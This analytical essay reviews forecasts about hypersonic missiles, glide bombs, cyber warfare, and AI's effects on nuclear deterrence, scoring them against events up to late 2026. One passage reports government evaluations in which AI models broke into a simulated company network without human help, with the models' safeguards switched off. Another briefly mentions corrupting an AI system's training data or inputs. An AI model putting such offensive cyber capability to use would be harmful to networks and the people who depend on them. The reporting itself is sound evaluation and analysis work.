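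| Oreshnik | Medium- or intermediate-range ballistic missile | Almost none, since few people saw it coming | Limited damage to a factory in Dnipro in November 2024 |
| UMPK | Wings and satellite guidance for old bombs; glides about 70 km | A crude weapon and a sign of Russian desperation | Ukraine has rarely stopped it, and Russia ordered over 70,000 for 2025 |

The forecast that nobody could intercept hypersonic missiles was wrong. A Patriot battery shot down a Kinzhal on 4 May 2023 with a type of interceptor that dates from the 1990s, and Ukraine reported stopping six more on 16 May. But a defence that fails three times out of four would probably let through most of ten Kinzhals fired at a city. Tracy compares the result with Patriot's dismal performance against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. It looks worse beside Israel's defence in April 2024, when most of the Iranian ballistic missiles that did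 not fail on their own were stopped. Israel had more interceptors and more warning, so differences between the missiles don't explain the whole gap.

The table also can't show which missile is harder to hit, because the Kinzhal rate is a share of Ukraine's attempts to intercept it, while the Tsirkon rate is a share of all the Tsirkons Russia used. If Ukraine didn't fire at some Kinzhals, it stopped less than a quarter of the total. Most of the figures come from Ukrainian reports.

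Glide bombs did what people had expected hypersonic missiles to do. They are small, slow and unpowered, so they give off little heat and reflect little radar, and Russia can drop them in large numbers from beyond the reach of Ukraine's air defences. They have helped Russian troops advance. Germany first used glide bombs in the Second World War, and no one had listed them among the emerging technologies.

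The war has hardly tested the claim that hypersonic missiles would upset deterrence, though it has tested the claim that defences would fail. The United States can stop only a few Russian ICBMs at most, so a glider that is harder to intercept adds little to Russia's ability to retaliate. A more serious worry is that fast, manoeuvring missiles could destroy command posts with little warning. Ellison and colleagues advise European governments to explain openly what their own hypersonic missiles are for, because rivals may see them as preparation for a first strike. No one can check their general forecast that emerging technologies will harm strategic stability "in the coming years", because it has no date or measure.

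### Normalization through use

Tracy calls the change in how people spoke about these weapons "normalization through use". Before a weapon's first use, people tend to treat it as either revolutionary or obsolete. Its performance then surprises them, and within months they describe it as an ordinary weapon with useful but modest effects. Milley first said there was no defence against hypersonic missiles, and later said the ones Russia had used had no "game-changing effects". Opinion of glide bombs moved the other way. People had seen them as a relic but came to see them as a serious threat, and NATO held a contest to find ways to counter them.

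Tracy finds a precedent in poison gas. Before the First World War, people imagined that nothing could protect against it, but by the end of the war soldiers regarded it much as they regarded high explosive. Unlike the "hype cycle", in which inflated hopes collapse and then settle, his theory covers weapons that people ignored or underrated as well as those they overrated. He thinks the process makes escalation less likely, because the weapons' owners lose some of their overconfidence and their rivals lose some of their fear.

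The evidence for the theory is mainly statements by officials and analysts, who had their own reasons for making them. NATO spokesmen would have wanted to calm the public about the Oreshnik whatever they privately believed. Tracy also left out small drones because they carry much smaller explosives. That is a fair way to define the category, but it excludes the weapon that has changed this war most. Expecting a new weapon to become normal is a good default forecast, as "moderate change" was for O'Hanlon's 29 fields, but it will miss the same rare cases. Tracy accepts that nuclear weapons were one of them.

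### The Oreshnik after the study

Tracy counts only one use of the Oreshnik, the attack on Dnipro. Russia has since fired it at the Lviv region on 9 January 2026 and at Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, on 24 May, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026). Euromaidan Press reported that a monitoring channel believed Russia launched a second missile that night and that it fell on Russian-occupied territory. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*, quoted a Russian lawmaker threatening a fourth strike in September, but none had been reported by early December.

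The later strikes support Tracy's view that the Oreshnik is less remarkable than it first seemed. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia launched Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, Zelensky says*, some analysts think it is an upgraded RS-26, which Russia first developed in 2011. *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) describes a leaked factory letter which suggests that a guidance fault makes the missile miss by tens of kilometres. An error that large would make it useless against a silo and, unless it carried a nuclear warhead, nearly useless against anything else.

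European leaders still do not see the use of the Oreshnik as normal. President Macron called the strike on Bila Tserkva "a form of escalation" and Chancellor Merz condemned it as reckless, DW reported. The missile's ability to carry nuclear warheads matters more to them than its accuracy. Russia seems to value that reaction, since three launches in 18 months have done far less damage than its glide bombs do in a week. Ukraine is testing interceptors meant to hit the Oreshnik above the atmosphere, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tests Space-Interceptor Weapons to Stop Russia's Oreshnik Missiles*.

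## Cyber warfare

A cyber attack uses computer code to steal, change or destroy data, or to stop machines that depend on computers. Forecasters began warning about cyber war in the early 1990s, and the leading sceptics answered them about twenty years later. States have carried out hundreds of cyber operations against one another since then, so the record is much larger than for hypersonic missiles or missile defence.

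### The early warnings

In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, the RAND analysts Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) used "cyberwar" more broadly than people do now, to mean warfare organised around knowing more than the enemy. They took the Mongol armies as a model because mounted messengers kept distant commanders in touch. They forecast that "neither mass nor mobility will decide outcomes" and that the side with better knowledge would have decisive advantages. They used "netwar" for struggles over what a whole society believes.

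The war in Ukraine counts against the forecast about mass. Both armies use drones to watch almost everything near the front, yet the numbers of shells, drones and soldiers still matter a great deal. Arquilla and Ronfeldt could reply that neither side knows much more than the other. Their idea of netwar has held up better. In 2016, Russian operatives used fake accounts and stolen emails to try to influence the American presidential election.

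Arquilla also published a fictional history, "The Great Cyberwar of 2002", in *Wired* in 1998. He discussed how to avoid such a war in *Be Prepared*, an interview with the German news site heise. No such war happened in 2002, and none has happened since.

In 1995 the Pentagon asked RAND to work out what attacks on computer networks would mean for the United States. Between January and June RAND ran an exercise called "The Day After ... in Cyberspace" six times, revising it as it went. The players were senior national security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). The scenario was a conflict around 2000 that set Iran against the United States and its allies and centred on a threat to Saudi Arabia. Players first advised on the crisis as computer failures spread, then dealt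 with the aftermath, and finally returned to the present to discuss how the government should prepare.

Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, drew seven features of this kind of conflict from the exercises:

- Attackers need expertise and network access but not much money.
- The lines between crime and war, and between foreign and domestic threats, blur.
- Attackers can manipulate what the public believes.
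- Intelligence agencies struggle to identify likely attackers.
- Victims may not know that an attack is under way, or who is behind it.
- Allies with weak networks make a coalition vulnerable.
- Distance no longer protects the American homeland.

RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare: A New Face of War* (1996) concluded that key assumptions of US military strategy were becoming obsolete. It recommended putting one White House office in charge of the US response, assessing the risk immediately, and studying a "minimum essential information infrastructure" that would keep the country running during an attack.

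The RAND analysts looked for agreement on how serious the threat was and found none, but the players almost always became more worried as the exercise went on. Molander, Riddile and Wilson's brief *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996) attributes this to learning and debate. Another explanation is that the players had spent hours imagining successful attacks, and people tend to think an event is more likely after picturing it in detail. The analysts also allowed that networks under constant attack might develop something like an immune system.

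Other forecasters were less careful. Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned in 2012 of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Neither gave a date, so neither warning can be proved wrong. But if the risk had been 10 per cent a year since 1991, the chance of 35 years without such an attack would be only about 2.5 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would be about 17 per cent.

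### Three sceptics

Martin Libicki of RAND argued in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009) that threats of cyber retaliation lack two advantages of nuclear deterrence. The victim of a nuclear attack usually knows who launched the missiles, and a country that fires one missile can fire another like it. A country hit by a cyber attack may not know who attacked it, or what damage its own reply would do. It may also be unable to repeat the reply, because the enemy can repair the weakness that the first one exploited. Libicki advised governments to rely mainly on defence, and expected cyber attacks to be useful mostly in support of ordinary military operations.

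Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, argued in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012) that no cyber attack had yet been an act of war and that one very probably never would be. Following the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he defined an act of war as a violent act that forces an opponent to do something and serves a political purpose. He classed the attacks that people called cyber war as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers.

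Erik Gartzke, an American political scientist, asked in "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013) what an attacker would gain. His argument runs as follows:

1. Most damage from a cyber attack is temporary, because the victim can restore its systems.
2. Temporary damage changes the balance of power only if the attacker exploits it before the victim recovers, and that usually takes soldiers, ships or aircraft.
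3. Threatening a cyber attack is a poor substitute, because a threat specific enough to be believed tells the victim what to fix.
4. Cyber attacks will therefore mostly assist military force, and will help countries that are already strong more than they help weak ones.

Rid's forecast would be wrong if a cyber attack killed people for a political purpose, and Gartzke's if a state made a lasting gain by cyber attack alone.

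### The record since 2007

| Operation | Known effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Government, bank and newspaper websites disrupted for about three weeks | NATO opened a cyber defence centre there |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges broken | Iranian hackers attacked American banks |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian malware wiped computers worldwide; about $10 billion in damage | Sanctions and criminal charges |
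| Ukraine, since 2022 | Satellite modems, a mobile phone network and some electricity supplies lost for hours or days | Little visible change in the fighting |
| Iran, June 2025 | Undisclosed help for American air strikes on nuclear sites | Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Undisclosed help for the American raid that captured President Maduro | No known cyber retaliation |

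Rid's forecast has held in all six cases. People died in the strikes on Iran and in the raid on Venezuela, but there is no public evidence that a cyberattack killed them. The closest thing to an exception was a 2024 ransomware attack, in which criminal hackers locked a company's computers and demanded payment. It delayed blood tests in London, and a hospital later said the delay had contributed to a patient's death. The attackers wanted money, so this wasn't war by Rid's definition.

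Rid's definition doesn't account for how much damage an attack can do short of war, though. NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and the shipping firm Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The drug company Merck's insurers refused to pay its claim, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck. Rid would have agreed with the judges, but anyone who relied on his title to decide how much to spend on security would have spent too little. In 2000, O'Hanlon similarly failed to foresee how vulnerable computers would make armed forces.

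Gartzke has the best record in the debate. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built together, broke perhaps a tenth of Iran's centrifuges, but within a few years Iran had about twice as many as before. The two countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, which they would have had less reason to do if the sabotage had lasted. The United States used cyber operations to support its strikes. Trinkunas and Lin note that the US government has acknowledged using such operations in both Iran and Venezuela, but it has not said how much they contributed. President Trump hinted that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas. Even if a cyber operation did cause the blackout, it helped a much stronger country carry out a raid with aircraft and soldiers, as Gartzke would have expected.

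Ukraine was the hardest test for the sceptics, because Russian hackers had already caused blackouts there in 2015 and 2016, and many Western commentators expected the 2022 invasion to open with a crippling cyber attack. Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on the first day, and Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks in the first six weeks. David Cattler and Daniel Black argued in *Foreign Affairs* that April that people who saw no cyber war had overlooked a large campaign. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment reviewed the evidence in December 2022 and concluded that destructive cyber attacks might have helped a little in the initial invasion but had since done negligible damage, and that Russian hackers were probably more useful as spies.

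A year later Russian hackers cut off service for several days at Kyivstar, a mobile phone company with about 24 million customers. The attack was more serious than any Bateman had reviewed, but it did not move the front line. Russia also had an easier way to cause lasting damage, since a missile can put a transformer out of action for months.

The RAND analysts were largely right about several of the features they identified, especially blurred boundaries, manipulation of the public and the vulnerability of the homeland. In 2021, for instance, a cyberattack by criminals led the operator of the largest American fuel pipeline to shut it for nearly a week. The closest real event to the scenario came in 2012, when hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The attack did not lead to war or stop the flow of oil.

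Forecasters were wrong about coalitions, at least in Ukraine. They had expected allies to be a source of weakness, but American companies and government teams helped Ukraine find intruders, and Ukraine moved government data to servers abroad. Forecasters were also too pessimistic about identifying attackers. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya within eight months, but that is far too slow for a president who must respond during an attack, which was the case that worried RAND.

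Better attribution also weakens one of Libicki's reasons for doubting cyber deterrence, but his conclusion still holds. Washington named the Russian unit behind NotPetya and charged its officers in 2020, but Russia attacked the satellite modems less than two years later. Naming the attacker evidently didn't raise the expected penalty enough to deter Russia.

### Would a cyber attack start a war?

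Other forecasts concerned escalation. In 2011 an American military official told *The Wall Street Journal* that if another country shut down the US power grid, the United States might put a missile down one of its smokestacks. In 2021 President Biden said that if the United States fought a real shooting war with a major power, a serious cyber breach would be the cause. His forecast remains untested because no such war has occurred.

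The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Some accompanied a war, but none started one. If each operation had carried a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance that none of the 272 would do so would be about 6.5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it would be 76 per cent. The risk from a typical cyber operation is therefore probably well below 1 per cent. But most of the 272 were espionage or minor disruption, so they are weak evidence about the danger of a blackout during a military crisis.

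Wargames can show how people might react to attacks that have never happened. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied six large games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional fighting had begun. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to attack computers, and they rarely answered a cyber attack with force.

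In 2019 Schneider and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University published a survey experiment on the American public. Some respondents read about a cyber attack and others about a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. Support for military retaliation was lower after the cyber attack, so people seemed to care how the damage was done as well as how bad it was.

These findings fit what leaders have done. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off air strikes and the United States carried out a cyber attack instead. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran after a destructive cyber attack on Albanian government networks in 2022, but it did not ask NATO to fight.

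Restraint in response to past cyberattacks doesn't establish that cyber operations calm a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* considers such claims using the Pentagon's definition of a crisis, a situation so serious that the president may consider committing forces. Few of the known operations took place in such conditions, so they provide little evidence about how cyber operations affect a crisis.

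The American strategists Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett make the more ambitious forecast that constant engagement with rivals' hackers will "contribute to stability" by clarifying which behaviour is acceptable. Their theory, described in Lawfare, influenced US policy from 2018. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt the infrastructure in a conflict. The intrusions didn't lead to fighting, but they suggest that the two governments had not agreed on what was acceptable.

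### Attacks on nuclear command

The most dangerous target of a cyberattack would be the network that nuclear-armed states use to detect attacks and send launch orders. Trinkunas and Lin write that cyber weapons and other emerging technologies have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation in Ukraine. But there is no public evidence that either side has disrupted a nuclear command network, so the war does not show whether doing so would lead to nuclear escalation.

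Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, calls existing views contradictory. Links between nuclear and conventional networks might make both sides cautious, or might draw them into a nuclear war that neither intended. *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview about the essay, sets out her three routes to escalation. In deliberate escalation, a leader chooses to strike, perhaps because hackers have disabled the enemy's forces. Inadvertent escalation, which Acton described, could be set off by spying on a command network. Accidental escalation could follow from a false warning or an unauthorised launch.

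Schneider uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break up as they lose their parts, to explain why some command networks are more vulnerable than others. Suppose 100 command posts all communicate through one hub. A random failure has about a 1 per cent chance of hitting the hub, but an attacker who finds it can cut off every post. If the posts instead connect to each other at random, with four links each on average, a large network breaks into small pieces only after random failures remove about three-quarters of the posts (1 − 1/4).

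A linked network is harder to destroy than a central hub, but it gives attackers more ways in and leaders less control over orders. A government that keeps a hub may prepare for its loss by letting commanders launch without permission, which raises the risk of an accident.

In a 2023 study, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, varying whether a team could hack the other side's nuclear command network and whether its own network was vulnerable. Teams that feared for their own networks did not rush to use nuclear weapons, which counts against the common forecast that leaders would "use them or lose them". They were, however, more inclined to automate or delegate launch decisions. Overconfidence led teams that could hack their opponent to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. The players knew that nobody would die, so the game is better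 evidence about how teams reason than about how often real leaders would escalate.

### Will the sceptics' lead last?

For thirty years, the weakest part of RAND's forecast was its claim that serious attacks would be cheap. Websites were cheap to disrupt, but Stuxnet took governments years of work and detailed knowledge of the machines it broke. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) is the best evidence so far that this is changing. Two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

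*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute that built the test network had spent five months building and securing it, and had not deliberately left a way in.

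The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards against harmful cyber use were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. All 12 attempts succeeded, which implies a success rate above roughly 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only on that network and under those conditions.

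*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

Forecasters have so far underestimated the speed of this progress. The institute measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat that projection too. In April the first model to complete an easier network, Claude Mythos Preview, did so in three of ten attempts. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, said he had expected models to take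 much longer to complete the harder network.

Cheap attacks would weaken two of the sceptics' arguments. Libicki thought attackers would run out of weaknesses to exploit, but this limits them less if a model can keep finding new ones. Gartzke's point that damage is temporary also matters less if the attacker can strike again as soon as the victim recovers. At $168 a run, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million, roughly the price of one cruise missile. Many would fail against networks with alert defenders, but a state could afford the failed attempts.

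Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. So far attacks have risen more slowly than test scores. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited a new kind of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

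Making cyber attacks easier doesn't by itself give states a reason to start a war. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Rid's forecast is therefore more likely than Gartzke's to be proved wrong, because more attacks on hospitals, power grids and water systems would make a politically motivated killing more likely without necessarily giving the attacker a lasting gain.

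The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, by late 2028. The forecast would be easier to score if it specified whether failed attempts count and how much of an attack AI must carry out, since criminals already use AI for parts of many attacks.

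## AI and nuclear deterrence

AI could affect nuclear deterrence in ways other than hacking. Researchers have also asked whether it could find hidden missiles, give leaders bad advice in a crisis, or become so valuable that rivals would attack each other's data centres. Most of their forecasts extend to 2040 or have no date.

### Three workshops in 2017

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 to explore whether AI would make nuclear war more or less likely by 2040. Between 15 and 19 people attended each one, and they included AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials. Geist and Lohn (2018) reported the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*

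The first workshop began with politics, on the premise that relations between states are easier to predict than AI. Participants worked through four futures and looked for uses of AI that might interest the countries involved:

- Russia gains a large lead in long-range nuclear weapons after New START collapses.
- China builds up to parity with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw.
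- A collapsing North Korean regime devastates its region.

Geist and Lohn describe three groups of experts who disagreed about how AI would affect deterrence. "Complacents" thought that finding missiles or judging a crisis would be too hard for AI even in 2040. "Alarmists" thought AI would make deterrence less stable, even if it didn't work, as long as a rival believed it did. "Subversionists" expected opponents to fool AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs. This could help stability if a country is confident it can keep its missiles hidden that way, or harm it if an attacker thinks it can fool the other side's warning system.

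Geist and Lohn's most detailed path to instability starts with mobile missiles, which Russia and China rely on heavily. AI could combine images and signals from many sensors to find the launchers, a worry that Lieber and Press also raised. But an unpublished RAND model showed that finding a launcher is not enough to destroy it, because it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. A launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 5 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres, compared with about 3 square kilometres after two minutes. In the model, destroying one launcher took three of the largest American submarine warheads with a ten-minute flight, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby.

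An attacker would therefore have to station weapons close to the launchers and might have only minutes to use them. The defender would see those weapons arriving and might fear that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn conclude that AI could be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". They suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance, which would be easier to check than limits on AI.

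Geist and Lohn's other main concern was AI advisers. Leaders who had seen AI outplay people in wargames might trust it in a real crisis, although there is no data from a nuclear exchange to train it on. An enemy might also believe it had found a launch pattern that the AI would mistake for something harmless. Geist and Lohn expected the danger to be greatest just after a new capability appeared, before people understood its limits. They thought AI could make early warning more reliable in the long run. A country might even share its AI adviser with its rival to prevent miscalculation, though the rival could then provoke that country right up to the point of escalation.

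### Thirty experts and twelve technologies

In autumn 2021, researchers at IFSH, a peace and security institute in Hamburg, asked 30 experts about twelve emerging technologies in the United States, Russia and China. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) describes the results. Four of the technologies were uses of AI: surveillance and command, weapons, cyber operations, and information warfare. The others included hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons, lasers, quantum technology and synthetic biology.

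Each expert answered up to 54 questions about a technology. In some, they rated its readiness in 2021 and its expected readiness in 2030 and 2040, from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has been proven in operation). In most of the others, they rated how far it could strengthen or weaken arms-race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles, from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent").

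Favaro and colleagues then used an algorithm called k-means clustering to sort the technologies into five groups, putting those with similar scores together. The group that most worried the experts combined AI for information warfare, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, although these have little in common technically. Favaro and colleagues use the term "negative multiplicity" for the overall picture, in which the expected effects are mostly bad, arrive at about the same time and sometimes resemble one another. They conclude that governments may need to regulate such technologies together.

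The grouping is weaker evidence than it looks, because k-means always returns as many groups as the user asks for. Here it sorted only twelve technologies, and one group contained only one. All the experts came from Western Europe and North America. They expected all twelve technologies to be usable in all three countries by 2040, and Favaro and colleagues suspect that the 2040 end date influenced that answer.

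A bigger problem is that the questions asked what a technology "could" do, but the main results are worded as predictions that all twelve "will weaken" either international stability or human security. An expert who scores a danger 4 out of 5 is rating how large it could be, not how likely it is. The missile forecasts of the 1990s also shifted from "could" to "will" as people repeated them.

The mix of questions also affected the results. The experts scored AI for surveillance and command as good for crisis stability, although this is the technology that would help find mobile missiles. Only one of the ten crisis-stability questions asked about a disarming first strike. Six asked about information, awareness and time to decide, where better surveillance naturally scores well.

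Favaro and colleagues also misreport Kott and Perconti's test of forecasts from the 1990s. They write that the forecasts were more accurate for physical technologies than for information technologies, but Kott and Perconti found the opposite. This finding is a reason to trust the experts' dates for AI somewhat more than their dates for lasers.

### Sabotage as deterrence

By 2025 some analysts were as worried about the race to build advanced AI as about the use of AI in nuclear forces. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how that race could cause instability, particularly between the United States and China. The best-known proposal came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

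Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might gain a lead that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. In their view, rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, with anything from secret cyber attacks to air strikes on data centres, and no state, knowing this, would make an aggressive bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

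Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack and strike back, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on AI projects that cannot survive an attack. This makes an AI project more like the unprotected bombers Wohlstetter described, which is an important weakness in the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the MAIM proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and two of them have offered alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks, and cite the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. Their strategy conflicts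 directly with MAIM, because rivals' threats of sabotage deter a country less when its data centres are better protected.

Other critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the threats would work at all. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would struggle to see how close a rival was. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that spies would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where it was close and 20 per cent of cases where it wasn't. An alarm would then be right only about 31 per cent of the time (0.08 ÷ 0.26), so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed no immediate danger.

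*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice. As stated, this objection is too strong, because any game with a finite number of players and options has an equilibrium if the players can randomize their choices. But the equilibrium may be a bad one, in which states sometimes race in secret and rivals sometimes attack by mistake.

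In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that states would be tempted to use sabotage with or without the proposal, so governments should try to make that temptation less dangerous. This answers critics who think the proposal would create the danger, but it doesn't show that the result would be stable, and most of the critics' arguments are about stability.

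The prediction of sabotage has some historical support. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear programme. But none of the three target countries had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not attack. Secret hacking between the United States and China is therefore a much safer forecast than air strikes on data centres.

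### Horowitz on trust and confidence

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the existing evidence cannot settle the argument about AI in nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives plausible reasons for both alarm and calm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, which makes errors more likely, and an officer who trusted it too much might not overrule it. But armed forces want their systems to work and have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think.

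Horowitz suggests that both sides may be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first. After it disappoints them, they may trust it too little, even once it has improved. He adds that a state's choices will depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, and that more confident states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. In a Texas National Security Review interview, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he discussed the risks of fighting at "machine speed", particularly for states whose ability to retaliate is insecure.

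Two examples fit the theory that states are more likely to automate their nuclear forces when they lack confidence in their ability to retaliate. The United States, which has a secure submarine force, decided to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber. Russia, which worries about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. But both decisions came before the theory, and nobody measures a state's confidence separately from its behaviour. If Pakistan automated its warning system, an observer could conclude from that alone that it had lacked confidence. To test the theory fairly, experts could rate each nuclear state's confidence now and compare the ratings with what those states do over the next decade.

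In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* overstates this as an agreement to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. Under the actual agreement, a president could still rely on AI for warning and advice while making the final decision, as Geist and Lohn feared.

### What the studies take for granted

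A forecast about AI and nuclear deterrence makes claims about whether a technology will exist, how well it will perform, how rivals will respond and how it will affect deterrence. Each study argues for some of these four claims and assumes the rest.

| Study | Argues for | Mostly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn, 2018 | How well AI could track missiles; how rivals would react | Large but limited progress in AI by 2040 |
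| Favaro and colleagues, 2022 | When devices will exist; effects on stability, from expert scores | The devices work as described |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Rivals will threaten sabotage; the threats can deter | Superintelligence is possible and gives a decisive lead |
| Horowitz, 2026 | How states will adopt AI; when that endangers stability | States act on how secure they think their forces are |

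Performance gets the least attention, although forecasters have often been wrong about it. Only Geist and Lohn used a quantitative model to test what a system would have to do, and they found that better AI alone would not be enough. Geist has since returned to the subject with other RAND researchers. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of four military competitions that AI could reshape.

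### Checking the forecasts in December 2026

Most of the claims that can be checked now are about the technology itself. Geist and Lohn thought AI might play parts of military wargames at superhuman level by 2040, and saw the computer game StarCraft as a step toward that. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players within a year of their forecast. The IFSH experts all gave AI for cyber operations the same readiness score for 2030, and hackers already use AI. The experts also expected hypersonic missiles to become much more usable by 2030, and Russia has since fired them in combat.

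RAND's political futures have held up fairly well too. New START has expired and China's arsenal has grown, but Russia has no large lead and China is far from parity. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 without using nuclear weapons. RAND did not assign probabilities to the four futures, so one can say only that they included some of what happened.

There is less evidence for judging forecasts about deterrence itself. The IFSH experts ranked hypersonic missiles among the worst technologies for crisis stability, but the war in Ukraine has hardly tested that claim. No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from pulling ahead. It is too early to judge the forecasts about the threat to mobile missiles and the influence of AI advisers, or most of the readiness scores for 2040.

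Some claims were worded too loosely to score. If no attack on an AI project is publicly known by 2040, supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can say that the threat worked, that no state made an "aggressive bid", or that the attacks were secret. Geist and Lohn report that workshop participants agreed AI had "significant potential" to upset the foundations of nuclear stability by 2040, which could be true even if those foundations hold.

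That second claim could become a checkable forecast:

There is a 30 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2040, the government of at least one nuclear-armed state will say publicly that it has changed the number, location or alert level of its nuclear weapons because a rival could use AI to find or attack them.

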